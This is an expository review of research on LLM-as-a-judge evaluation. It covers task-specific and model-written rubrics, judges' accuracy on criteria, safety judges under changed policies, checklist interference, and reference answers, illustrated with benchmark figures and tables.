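Later work tested criteria that a judge would be less likely to come up with on its own. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compared how well several Qwen models judged responses on HealthBench, the test of medical conversations, with different guidance. The judges had no rubric, five generic criteria (such as accuracy and completeness), 37 criteria that many conversations share, or criteria that physicians wrote for the specific conversation. For each conversation, the judges scored a good and a bad response, and Dhole counted how often the good one scored higher.

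The physicians' task-specific criteria consistently gave the highest accuracy, and the 37 shared criteria also beat having no rubric. The five generic criteria often produced ties because the judges found that both responses satisfied them. Even a judge that applies a criterion well can't use it to separate good responses from bad ones if nearly every response meets it.

However, the comparison favours task-specific criteria in two ways. First, physicians wrote the good responses, while a model wrote the bad ones by answering the same question while trying to satisfy criteria from other, randomly chosen conversations. Such a response tends to miss what matters in the case at hand, which is what task-specific criteria check, so the test provides little evidence about subtle failures. Second, the judge gave a single score when it had no rubric, but with a rubric it judged each criterion separately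 and a program added up the points. Part of the gain may come from the extra decisions and the finer scale.

### When a model writes the criteria

Physicians can't write a rubric for every question users ask, so Dhole also had a model, Qwen3-14B, write rubrics. A smaller Qwen model scored physician-written responses to 300 questions, using either the physicians' criteria or Qwen3-14B's. The table compares the two sets of scores.

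| Source of the criteria | Rank correlation with scores from physicians' criteria | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 1 | 0.37 |
| Model, no examples | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| Model, with random examples of physicians' rubrics | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Model fine-tuned on physicians' rubrics | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Model, with rubrics from similar questions | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The last line is RubricRAG, Dhole's own method. It finds the 20 most similar questions that already have physicians' rubrics and shows them to the model as examples. This gave the best ranking of responses, but its correlation with the ranking from the physicians' criteria was only 0.55, so many responses were still in a different order.

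Without examples, the average score fell by 40 points out of 100, although the responses were the same. One published rubric suggests why. It was written for a conversation in which a user in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The model wrote five criteria with positive points, totalling 17, and five with negative points, totalling −17. Negative points are for faults, but the model phrased these criteria as virtues, such as avoiding advice on home management or not downplaying the urgency. A judge that applied the rubric literally would give a perfect response 17 − 17 = 0 points, and would give full marks to a response that met the positive criteria but made all five mistakes.

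If this error was common, it would explain much of the low average. Random examples raised the average to nearly the level of the physicians' criteria but improved the ranking only slightly. They probably taught the model more about how points work than about what matters in a given case. Examples from similar questions improved the ranking further.

The rubrics also differed in content. Without examples, the model missed 56% of the physicians' criteria by one measure of similarity, and 56% of its own criteria matched none of theirs. When the model was given rubrics from similar questions, both figures fell to about 41%. Some of the unmatched criteria may still be reasonable, since two physicians would not write identical lists either. But for the woman in labour, the physicians penalised telling her to do manoeuvres that nobody can perform on themselves while giving birth. The rubric the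 model wrote without examples contained only a general warning against procedures that need equipment the post doesn't have.

A model can also research a task before writing the rubric. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent explore a software project and write criteria for fixing a reported problem. Each criterion has a weight of 1, 2 or 3. A judge then reads a proposed fix (a patch), but not the rest of the project, and decides which criteria the fix meets. The score is the weighted share of criteria met.

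On 400 tasks that had both working and failing patches, Gerek and colleagues' judge, which used a rubric, scored the working patch higher in 83% of pairs on average, with ties counted as half. They did not run the same judge without a rubric, so we can't tell how much the criteria helped.

Their results do show that some criteria were unsuitable. The patches that the projects' own developers had adopted scored only 0.81 on average, and 47 of the 500 scored below 0.5. Other working patches scored 0.87 if their code resembled the developers' patch and 0.78 if it didn't. The agent never saw the developers' code and was instructed to accept any correct solution, but some of its criteria still seem to have required one particular way of solving the problem and penalized correct patches that solved it differently.

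The criteria the agent writes also depend partly on chance. When the researchers had the judge rescore the same patches with the same rubric, a patch's score typically varied by 0.02. When they had the agent write a new rubric, scores varied by 0.08. A comparison between two coding systems therefore needs to use the same rubric for both, and even then a small difference could disappear under a different, equally plausible rubric.

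### Work that resists being split into criteria

Rubrics may not suit every kind of work, even when people write them carefully. *JudgmentBench*, a benchmark of expert legal work, found that comparing two pieces of work directly was more effective than scoring each one with a rubric.

In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues list decomposability as a core property, meaning that a rubric's criteria should be independent units. The criteria for good legal advice often aren't independent. Suppose two memos advise a client on whether to sue. Both cite the right cases, state the filing deadline, estimate the damages and mention that a key witness may refuse to testify, so both meet every criterion. One memo explains that the case would fail without the witness and bases its advice on that. The other mentions the problem on page nine and recommends suing. A lawyer would see at once which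 memo is better, but a weighted sum scores them equally because the value it gives each point doesn't depend on how the rest of the memo uses it.

Whoever wrote the rubric could add a criterion about the witness, but only after seeing that this was the decisive point in this case. Rubrics work best when someone can say in advance what a good answer must contain, and when the importance of each requirement depends little on the rest of the answer. Direct comparison doesn't need a list of requirements, because the judge can weigh whatever difference turns out to matter.

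This doesn't show that written criteria are harmful in legal work, because comparing two pieces and scoring each by rubric differ in format as well as in guidance. A judge could also compare two memos using a rubric. The better of two memos can still be bad advice, so comparison alone may not tell a client what they need to know.

### How often judges misapply a clear criterion

To measure how well judges apply criteria, researchers need cases where the correct verdict is clear. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 cases, each pairing one criterion with one output. About two-thirds of the outputs were research reports, and the rest were records of coding agents at work. The researchers removed criteria that were subjective, ambiguous or impossible to check from the material. Two groups of people labelled every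 case independently, agreed on 90.4% of them, and resolved the rest by rechecking the evidence.

The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding-agent records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.947 | 0.865 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.914 | 0.894 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.917 | 0.850 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.881 | 0.716 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.516 | 0.617 |
| Human annotators, average | 0.945 | 0.905 |

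The best judges were about as accurate as the people. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because the final labels came from the same people's answers. Every judge here except Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate on coding records than on reports; Llama-3.1-8B was close to guessing on both. The coding records average about 49,000 tokens (word fragments), seven times the length of the reports, and the evidence for one criterion can be spread across dozens of actions.

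These error rates compound over a whole rubric. If a judge is right about each criterion 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every item of a ten-item rubric right only 35% of the time. A mistake on one item may not matter much for an average score, but it matters a great deal if that item concerns a dangerous action.

Peng and colleagues reviewed the leading judges' mistakes and found two main kinds. In some cases, the judge overlooked part of a stated requirement. For example, one criterion asked whether a coding assistant avoided revealing its hidden instructions. The assistant correctly refused to show the user a secret key, but cited the hidden rule as its reason. The judge passed it because it had kept the key secret. In other cases, the judge noticed a violation but excused it. One criterion required the agent to read a file before editing it, and Gemini 3.1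 Pro excused the agent for not doing so because the agent had just created the file.

In other cases, the judge added a requirement that wasn't in the criterion. One research report correctly described GitHub's filters for code that matches public sources, but Claude Opus 4.7 marked the criterion as unmet because the report didn't explicitly call the filters a necessary safeguard. Judges also sometimes replaced a criterion with a more familiar one. When a rule required an agent to write to the user in Chinese, DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English.

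Judges produce misses when they overlook a requirement and false alarms when they add one. Peng and colleagues don't report how often each occurs, but they found that the balance depends on the judge and the task. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records, often treating optional steps as required, but lenient on research reports, where it accepted partial reasoning.

They also told six judges to pass an output only if it met the criterion explicitly and completely. On coding records, this raised balanced accuracy by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 8.5 for GPT-OSS-120B, but lowered it by 9.2 for Kimi K2.6, which had been the most accurate of the six. Presumably the instruction helped judges that had been too lenient, and Kimi K2.6 had not been. These figures are rough because they come from about 170 records, of which perhaps 30 failed their criterion. One changed verdict on a failing record can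 move balanced accuracy by about two points.

Running the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps only with errors that vary from run to run. Three to five runs usually brought most of the available gain. But GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and on those a majority vote made the wrong verdict more likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made mostly different errors, with the overlap between two judges averaging 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. A vote among different models may therefore correct more errors than repeated runs of one, though the study didn't test this.

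### The same change with different scores

A case from Gerek and colleagues shows how much one misreading can matter. A user of Django, a framework for building websites, asked for a new default permission setting for uploaded files. The solution was a one-line change. Twelve coding systems made effectively the same change, and some also edited documentation or added a file.

Four of the nine criteria, worth 11 of the rubric's 21 points, depended only on that line, so the judge's reading of it decided more than half of the score. The judge found that five of the twelve patches met all four criteria and that the other seven met none. Four of the patches contained only the changed line, and three of these scored 0.76 while the fourth scored 0.24.

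The judge may have had to guess whether some criteria were met, because it saw only the patch. The criteria included, for example, whether files would get the right permissions through both upload routes, which depends on existing code that no patch needed to change. The agent that wrote the rubric had read that code. Criteria can therefore be clear to whoever wrote them even when the judge lacks the information to check them.

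This was an unusually bad case. When the researchers repeated each judgment five times, the judge was inconsistent on only 4.8% of the combinations of patch and criterion. But the case also shows that errors on separate criteria need not be independent. If the judge makes the same mistake on all four questions, splitting the judgment into four doesn't average the mistake out.

### Predicting the verdict from the criterion alone

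A judge's verdicts can sometimes be predicted without seeing the outputs, which might seem impossible if the judge really compares outputs with criteria. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on HealthBench. Four models answered the medical questions, and Qwen2.5-7B judged the answers by the physicians' criteria. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of each criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers. Longer criteria and those with words such as "fails" and "not" were more likely to get the verdict "not met".

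A perfect judge's verdicts could be just as predictable from the wording of the criteria, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Almost any medical answer will meet "advises seeing a doctor if symptoms get worse", while few will name a particular second-choice drug with its correct starting dose. Criteria that describe serious mistakes will usually be unmet, because most answers don't make those mistakes. To show that the wording misleads the judge, the researchers would have to predict the judge's errors from the wording, which requires correct labels as well as verdicts. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established causality.

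Their follow-up experiment gives better evidence of a problem. They had another model, Mistral-7B, write two answers to the same question, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge changed its verdict in the right direction in only 37.7% of 493 such pairs. Based on the counts, it accepted 59% of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and rejected 60% of those meant to violate it, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.60. Some of the errors may come from Mistral-7B's answers, although the researchers inspected the pairs by hand.

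Another experiment kept the answer the same and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. These figures are harder to interpret, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that never mentions antibiotics fails both a criterion that it recommend them and a criterion that it advise against them. The judge returned "not met" both times in 82% of cases for the first model's answers, which may often have been correct.

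All these experiments use a small, older model as the judge. Recent models score much higher in the study by Peng and colleagues, which suggests that the weak response to changed answers is largely a problem of weak judges.

### Safety judges and unfamiliar policies

Even strong judges can have trouble when a criterion conflicts with their training. Alloula and colleagues tested this with two kinds of added information: explanations of unfamiliar terms and changes to the safety policy.

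The explanations often helped when the judge needed them. On 194 English requests with slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the new term raised the average F1 score by 0.06. (F1 combines the share of unsafe requests that a judge flags with the share of its flags that are right.) GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations of local terms brought no consistent benefit, and the judges kept their verdicts on more than 70% of the requests. They may have kept them because they already knew the terms. Judges changed their verdicts more often on requests with rarer words, which is consistent with this. Irrelevant explanations did little harm.

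The judges had more trouble with changes of policy. One new policy classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. Another classified any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a request for help resources. To follow these policies on the multilingual requests, the judges would have had to change more than 15% of their verdicts. They changed about 5%, and their accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

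The judges seem to have understood the policies. When Alloula and colleagues kept the definitions but asked for "class 1" or "class 2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts, though still fewer than they should have. Most judges also correctly applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. The exceptions included the Claude models, which got between 15% and 45% of the cases wrong when the requests were harmful in the ordinary sense. The judges apparently learned a meaning of "unsafe" in training that a written definition doesn't fully replace. A model that resists labeling dangerous requests as safe may be behaving as its developer intended, but it is a poor judge for anyone with a different policy.

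These results seem to conflict with those of Weng and colleagues, whose judges readily followed a more lenient policy. But their sample deliberately included many cases on which the two policies disagreed, and both policies covered the same risks, while one of the policies here reversed the status of whole subjects. These differences can't fully explain the conflict, because the policy here that made every mention unsafe was also a change in strictness. However, that policy was stricter, not more lenient, and the judges here assessed users' requests instead of agents' behaviour.

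A company that writes its own policy could easily miss this problem. If the policy and the judge's training lead to the same verdict in most of its test cases, the judge will score well whether or not it uses the policy. A better test would use cases where they lead to different verdicts.

### Fixing the reading, checking the evidence and aligning the scale

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RULERS, a procedure meant to make judges apply a rubric more consistently without retraining them. It is for tasks such as essay marking, where a human rubric and human scores already exist.

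RULERS starts by producing a single interpretation of the rubric. A model turns the human rubric into a list of traits, a checklist for each, descriptions of the score levels, and rules about what counts as evidence. The program saves this version and uses it unchanged for every text. Otherwise the judge might interpret "well organised" one way for one essay and another way for the next.

The program then divides each text into numbered units, such as sentences. For each checklist item, the judge decides whether the feature is absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2), and cites evidence from the text. The program checks mechanically that the evidence follows the rules, for instance that a quotation really appears in the essay. This can expose an invented quotation, but it can't establish that a real one supports the judge's decision. The decisions for each trait are averaged:

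μ = Σ dⱼ / 2n

Here dⱼ is the decision on one item and n is the number of items for the trait. If an essay gets 2, 2, 1 and 0 on the four items for organisation, μ is 5/8. On a scale from 1 to 6 this becomes 1 + 5 × 5/8, or about 4.1, which the program rounds to 4.

Finally, RULERS aligns the results with the human scale. It fits a regression on 200 human-scored texts to predict the human score from the trait scores and other signals in the judge's output. It then matches the distribution of predicted scores to that of the human scores. For example, if a new essay's predicted score is higher than those of 70% of the 200 texts, the essay receives the score at the 70th percentile of the human scores. This corrects a judge that is too harsh or too lenient, or that gives nearly everything a 4.

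Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Since the final stage could improve almost any judge, the fairest comparison applies the same alignment to a judge that simply reads the rubric and gives a score. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Test set | Rubric in the prompt | The same, aligned to human scores | RULERS |
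|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Essays by learners of English (DREsS) | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Text generated from data (WebNLG) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

Alignment alone accounts for about a third of the gain on the two sets of essays and a little over half on the summaries and the text generated from data. The rest of the gain is large for the essays, but for the other two sets it is small enough to be chance. When the alignment used 100 human-scored summaries instead of 200, RULERS did worse than the simple aligned judge (0.34 against 0.37).

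It is less clear which part of the procedure is responsible for the improvement. Removing any one of the fixed interpretation, the evidence or the matching of distributions lowered agreement on all four test sets, which is some evidence that each helps, but most of the drops were within the margin of error. On student essays, agreement stayed between 0.66 and 0.68 whichever part the researchers removed, far above the simple aligned judge's 0.54.

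All of these reduced versions kept the regression, which can estimate from human scores how much each trait matters. The simple judge gives it only one number. Much of the advantage on essays may therefore come from learning how human markers weigh the traits, which written rubrics often don't specify. Simpler ways of collecting separate trait scores might benefit as much from the same regression.

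The judges in these tests were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models, all now old, and a stronger judge may have less to gain. RULERS also fixes its interpretation of the rubric, so if the rubric is vague or leaves something out, it will apply the same flawed reading to every text.

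## Do checklists help, and should items be judged together or one at a time?

The argument for splitting a rubric into yes-or-no items is that a narrow question is easier to decide than an overall grade, and that people can inspect the result. For the shop's reply about opened headphones, a "no" to "Does the reply apply the 14-day limit?" explains more than a score of 3 out of 5, because it shows what the judge objected to and lets the shop check whether the judge was right.

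Two methods from 2024, CheckEval and TICK, helped establish the use of checklists. CheckEval breaks a general quality, such as fluency, into questions that apply to every text, while TICK has a model write a new list for each instruction. In *AutoChecklist*, Zhou and Tan (2026) tested versions of both with GPT-5 as the judge. On 100 pairs of responses, TICK's checklists gave the response people preferred a higher score in 75 pairs, a lower score in 10, and the same score in 15. On summaries, scores from CheckEval's fluency questions had a rank correlation of 0.82 with expert ratings. But these tests didn't include the same judge without a checklist, so they can't show that the checklists improved its judgments.

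### Judges with and without a checklist

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* They had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways. One prompt asked for precise items tied to the instruction. Four variants of that prompt asked, respectively, for items that anticipate the right answer, half as many items, one and a half times as many items, and a list that the model then criticised and revised. The sixth method used TICK's prompt.

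Eight judges, ranging from small open models to GPT-4o, then chose the better answer in 885 pairs from LLMBar and some older test sets, and scored 250 responses from 1 to 5 on InFoBench, a set of instructions with detailed requirements. Without a checklist, the judge wrote its reasons and then gave a verdict. With one, it answered each item and then gave an overall verdict, deciding how much each item mattered. The checklist was therefore compared with free reasoning, which is harder to beat than an immediate verdict.

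The researchers suspected that a checklist is most useful when the judge is inconsistent, so they also tried using it selectively. Each judge first compared every pair ten times without a checklist. If the less popular answer got at least k votes, the judge compared the pair again with the checklist. A pair whose votes split seven to three would get a checklist if k was 3, but would keep its original verdict if k was 4. When the judge gave scores instead of comparing pairs, the rule used the standard deviation of the ten scores.

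Using checklists selectively brought a statistically significant gain in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method on the paired answers. GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B improved with all six methods, Qwen2.5-7B with five and Qwen2.5-32B with three. The other four judges showed no significant gain with any method. Because the judges were choosing between two answers, the gains suggest that they got better at telling the stronger answer from the weaker one.

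None of the 48 combinations showed a significant gain on direct scoring. That test could have missed small improvements because it had fewer examples and the human scores were inconsistent. The reported correlation between the human scores was 0.35 on the easier instructions and 0.52 on the harder ones.

Using a checklist for every pair also tended to help. Six of the eight judges were least accurate without one. GPT-4o was an exception and did worst with the revised checklists. No method of writing checklists was consistently best, but the methods often produced similar items, so their ranking may partly reflect chance.

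Furuhashi and colleagues also looked for harmful items. They took checklists that had moved Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts away from the human ones and removed one item at a time. About 40% of the removals brought the judge closer to the human verdict. But many removals would appear to help even if the items had no real effect, and most of the changes were small. The researchers also read the 204 items that seemed most harmful and found 177 of them reasonable.

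The researchers take this as a sign that human scoring is inconsistent, but a reasonable checklist item can also mislead a judge. In one example, the user asked which programming language a short piece of code was written in. The human score for the response was 5 out of 5, and Qwen2.5-7B's score matched it when the model had no checklist. The generated checklist included an item on whether the response identified the "printf" function as characteristic of C, which is a good reason for the answer, but the user hadn't asked for reasons. The judge's score fell when it used this checklist.

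### Finding badly worded items

Disagreement between people and AI judges can show which checklist items need rewriting. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) had five models apply a 21-item checklist to 38 papers on post-traumatic stress. The checklist assesses how well a paper reports a statistical method that groups people by how they change over time. The models judged each item separately, and their average agreement with human experts ranged from about 10% on one item to nearly 100% on others.

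Agreement was lowest on the item about whether the paper included plots of the estimated trajectories for each statistical model. The AI judges often found one plot and answered yes, but the experts required plots for all the models. The judges made the same mistake on an item about the number of people in each group. The researchers split that item in two, one for the final model and one for all the models tested. They also made vague items more specific and dropped four items.

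Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on these papers. Some of that rise was automatic, because some of the dropped items had very low agreement. The researchers also converted the old human answers to fit the new items, which may have introduced errors. Kappa was also about 0.60 on two new sets of papers, but the models had not applied the original checklist to those.

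Better agreement on items didn't always produce a better ranking of papers. GPT-5 mini's kappa with the experts rose from 0.52 to 0.73, but the rank correlation between its total scores and theirs fell from 0.63 to 0.41. With only 38 papers, the drop could be due to chance. The remaining items may also have been easy to agree on but of little use in separating good papers from bad ones.

### How one item affects another

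When a judge receives a whole checklist, its verdict on one item can depend on the others in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. The researchers measured it by comparing verdicts on items judged alone and with the full list, comparing smaller lists with larger ones, changing the order of the items, and adding irrelevant items from other conversations.

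On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave 88.7% of items the same verdict whether it judged them one at a time or with the full list. All the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations, mainly because the lists had up to ten items and a single change broke the match. Reordering the list changed about 10% of verdicts, almost as many as adding the other items did. Much of the difference may therefore come from an item's position, or from sensitivity to any change in the prompt, rather than from the content of the other items.

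Repeating the same prompt changed no more than 2% of verdicts, so the researchers rule out random variation. But their judges always gave the most probable output, which makes repeated verdicts agree even when two verdicts are almost equally probable. In those cases, a small change to the prompt could change the verdict.

Shorter lists didn't always help much. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B changed 10.5% of its verdicts when it judged two items together instead of separately, and 11.6% when it judged eight together. Length mattered more on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions scored from 0 to 4, where the average difference between separate and joint scores grew from 0.20 points with two items to 0.36 with eight.

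Interference can also leave the total unchanged. In one case, Qwen3-14B scored an answer 3 for comprehension, 3 for factual support and 4 for readability when it judged each quality alone. When it judged them together, it gave 4, 2 and 4. The total was 10 both times, but anyone using the individual scores to improve the answer would have reached different conclusions.

These results don't establish which verdict is right. When the researchers used GPT-4.1's verdicts on HealthBench as a reference, separate judging was closer to them for two of the four judges and joint judging for the other two. The largest difference, 4.4 percentage points, favoured joint judging. Seeing related items together may sometimes give the judge useful context.

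To reduce interference, the researchers trained judges to treat each item in a list as they would alone. The judge writes an assessment of the whole list, and a program splits it into one passage per item. A slowly updated copy of the judge then processes each passage with only the relevant item in its prompt. Training moves the judge's word probabilities towards the copy's.

After this training, Qwen3-8B's separate and joint scores all matched on 59% of ResearchQA answers, up from 22%. Qwen3-32B didn't improve on HealthBench. A judge can also become more consistent by moving towards its own worse verdicts. Qwen3-8B became more consistent on HealthBench, but its joint verdicts agreed with GPT-4.1 73.1% of the time, down from 77.3%.

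People have a similar problem, called the halo effect, in which their impression of one quality affects their scores for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in AI judges and human raters on two sets of student essays. No AI judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters on either set, so the halo effect is not a reason to prefer human raters.

### One item at a time or the whole list

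Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, tested directly whether separate judging is more accurate. In each of their benchmark's 3,486 cases, the judge decides whether a response meets one requirement of an instruction. The table shows balanced accuracy, in percent, on a sample of these cases. "Reasons" means the judge gave an explanation before its verdict.

| Judge and cases | One item, reasons | Whole list, reasons | One item, no reasons | Whole list, no reasons |
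|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, all | 82.2 | 70.4 | 75.5 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4.1, easy | 95.7 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4.1, hard | 63.2 | 59.0 | 56.0 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, all | 77.4 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, easy | 88.0 | 77.2 | 79.7 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, hard | 62.8 | 57.6 | 51.0 | 49.0 |

Overall, judges that gave reasons were 7 to 12 points more accurate when they judged checklist items one at a time than when they judged the whole list together. Giving reasons raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points in either format.

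However, the way the researchers built the benchmark exaggerates the advantage of separate judging. Four models, including GPT-4.1, first judged whole lists, and the researchers kept only the items on which the models disagreed. The four then judged those items one at a time, with reasons. If they all agreed, their verdict became the correct answer and the item went into the easy subset. GPT-4.1 had therefore already given the "correct" answer to every easy item when judging items separately, so its 95.7% mostly reflects how consistently it repeated its own verdicts.

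The hard subset is a fairer test, because two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, settled those cases. With reasons, separate judging was better there by about 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 5 for Qwen2.5-32B. Even these gains may be too high, because every hard item had also caused disagreement in whole-list judging. People who checked 160 cases from both subsets agreed with 85% of the labels, so some labels are probably wrong.

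GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as a judge, had a balanced accuracy of only 55.97% on the full hard subset, little better than guessing. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, reached 83.0%. The o3 model scored 84.8%, but it had helped decide the correct answers.

In another test, Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 score the same responses. When the judges saw whole lists and gave no reasons, they considered between 55% and 80% of requirements met, depending on the judge. When they judged each item separately and gave reasons, the range narrowed to 62–74%. The judges became more alike in strictness, but not necessarily more accurate.

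Peng and colleagues provide better evidence on accuracy because they used human labels. On research reports, putting several criteria into one call had small and mixed effects on the accuracy of six judges. On the much longer records of coding agents, all six became less accurate, often by more than 10 points, once a call contained four or five criteria.

Separate judging may matter less for shorter material. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three recent judges on essays, chat replies and similar texts, with items judged both together and separately. They mainly wanted to know whether cheap classifiers could replace AI judges, and they reached the same answer with both formats. This suggests that the format doesn't dramatically change accuracy, though the evidence is indirect. They also note that separate judging increases cost proportionally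 much less than it increases the number of calls.

### From items to one verdict

Even accurate item verdicts can lead to a poor overall verdict, depending on how a developer combines them. Zhou and Tan describe two common scores, the share of items that get a "yes" and the weighted share that Gerek and colleagues used for code. A developer can also require every item to pass.

Suppose the shop checks each reply against twelve items, and the judge is right on each item 95% of the time, with independent errors. If a reply must pass all twelve, a sound reply is accepted only 0.95¹² ≈ 54% of the time. For 90% of sound replies to pass, the judge would need to be right on each item about 99.1% of the time.

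Averaging has the opposite problem. If a reply gives the wrong return period but meets the other eleven items, a perfect judge scores it 11/12, or 0.92, so it would pass if the pass mark were 0.9. Giving the return period a weight of 100 and every other item a weight of 20 would lower the score to 0.69.

The next table compares three rules, using the judge that is right 95% of the time. The faulty reply fails only the item on the return period.

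| Rule | Sound replies accepted | Faulty replies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve items must pass | 54% | 3% |
| At least eleven must pass (a pass mark of 0.9) | 88% | 59% |
| Only the return-period item decides | 95% | 5% |

The strictest rule catches the most faulty replies, but only two percentage points more than the last rule, and it rejects 46% of sound replies instead of 5%. The other eleven items add many chances for a false alarm and almost no information about this fault. They matter for other faults, so the shop could make the return period a requirement and average the rest.

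These figures hold only if the judge's errors are independent, and the one-line code change showed that they may not be. If the judge made all its mistakes on the same replies, 95% of sound replies would pass all twelve items.

Having several judges vote on each item could reduce the errors, but probably by less than if the judges erred independently. Rao and Callison-Burch found that when one judge was wrong, another gave the same wrong verdict more often than independent errors would produce.

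## When does a reference answer help a judge, and when does it mislead?

With a checklist, the judge still has to work out whether each item is true. A reference answer can spare it that work, because the judge only has to compare two answers. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often accepted wrong solutions to mathematics problems, even problems it could solve when asked directly. Reading a faulty solution seemed to lead it into the same mistake. They had GPT-4 solve each problem before it saw the answers, then put its solution in the judging prompt as a reference. In a small test, this reduced its failures from 14 of 20 to 3 of 20. Having it reason through the problem while judging instead reduced them to 6.

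Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) found the same effect on a larger scale in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. They had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark 1,151 answers that GPT-3.5 had written to school and textbook physics questions. Three people had also marked the answers. The researchers measured error as the distance between the AI mark and the human mark, as a share of the marks available. Giving the models the official solution reduced the error of their average mark from 0.127 to 0.083.

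On the 652 answers that people gave full marks, the judges' error hardly changed (0.079 without the solution and 0.084 with it). Nearly all the improvement therefore came from faulty answers, where the average error must have fallen from about 0.19 to 0.08. This means the solution made the judges better at telling faulty answers from sound ones, rather than just stricter.

Without the reference solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that people gave zero. With the solution, only two such cases remained. One of the 13 answers was to a question about the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 left out air pressure and answered 4.2 million newtons instead of 28 million.

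The opposite error, in which every model gave zero to an answer with full human marks, rose from 9 cases to 12. These answers typically differed from the solution in rounding or wording, such as 9.361 yards where the textbook had 9.4. The increase is too small to mean much, and the prompt with the solution also told the judges to be strict. The human markers had seen the same solutions, so the judges may agree with them more than they would with markers who had not.

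### One right answer or many acceptable ones

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho compared showing a judge reference answers with showing it source material, meaning whatever an output was supposed to respect. They kept the judge and its instructions the same and changed only the material it could see. Their main judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assessed each output three times.

The table shows results for two kinds of task. In the first, the judge assessed a correct and an invented answer to each of 500 questions that have only one correct answer. In the second, it looked for errors in individual sentences of news summaries. Some of the shares of flagged outputs are calculated from the balanced accuracy and other figures in the study.

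| Task | Material added | Defective outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer questions | None | about 83% | 54% | 0.645 |
| Single-answer questions | Source passage | 85% | 15% | 0.852 |
| Single-answer questions | Reference answer | 88% | 4% | 0.919 |
| News summaries | None | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| News summaries | Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
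| News summaries | Source article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| News summaries | Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

On single-answer questions, the judge did better with the reference than with the source passage. Part of this advantage is automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference and the judge has little reason to reject it. Detecting wrong answers is a fairer test, and the reference helped only slightly more there. The judge caught 88% of wrong answers with the reference and 85% with the passage.

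On news summaries, giving the judge a reference worked no better than giving it none. This is probably because two good summaries of an article can include different facts, so the judge may mark a true statement as wrong when the reference summary leaves it out. The shop could have the same problem with its replies about headphones. If a reply correctly adds that the customer can exchange the opened pair for another model, a judge with only a one-line reference might treat this as made up.

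More surprisingly, a correct reference did harm even when the judge also had the article. It removed 82% of the article's benefit to precision, the share of flags that are right. The judge's discrimination (d′) was about 0.6 with no material, 1.5 with the article alone, and 1.0 with both the article and the reference. Kumar and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the relevant passage in an article. They also kept the rest of the prompt fixed, so telling the judge to treat the reference as only one of several acceptable summaries might still reduce the harm.

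Two further runs gave nearly identical results for both kinds of task, but each result comes from one dataset and one judge. On the summaries, the researchers counted a complaint if the judge made it in any of its three runs, which increased the number of false alarms in every condition. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the absolute numbers.

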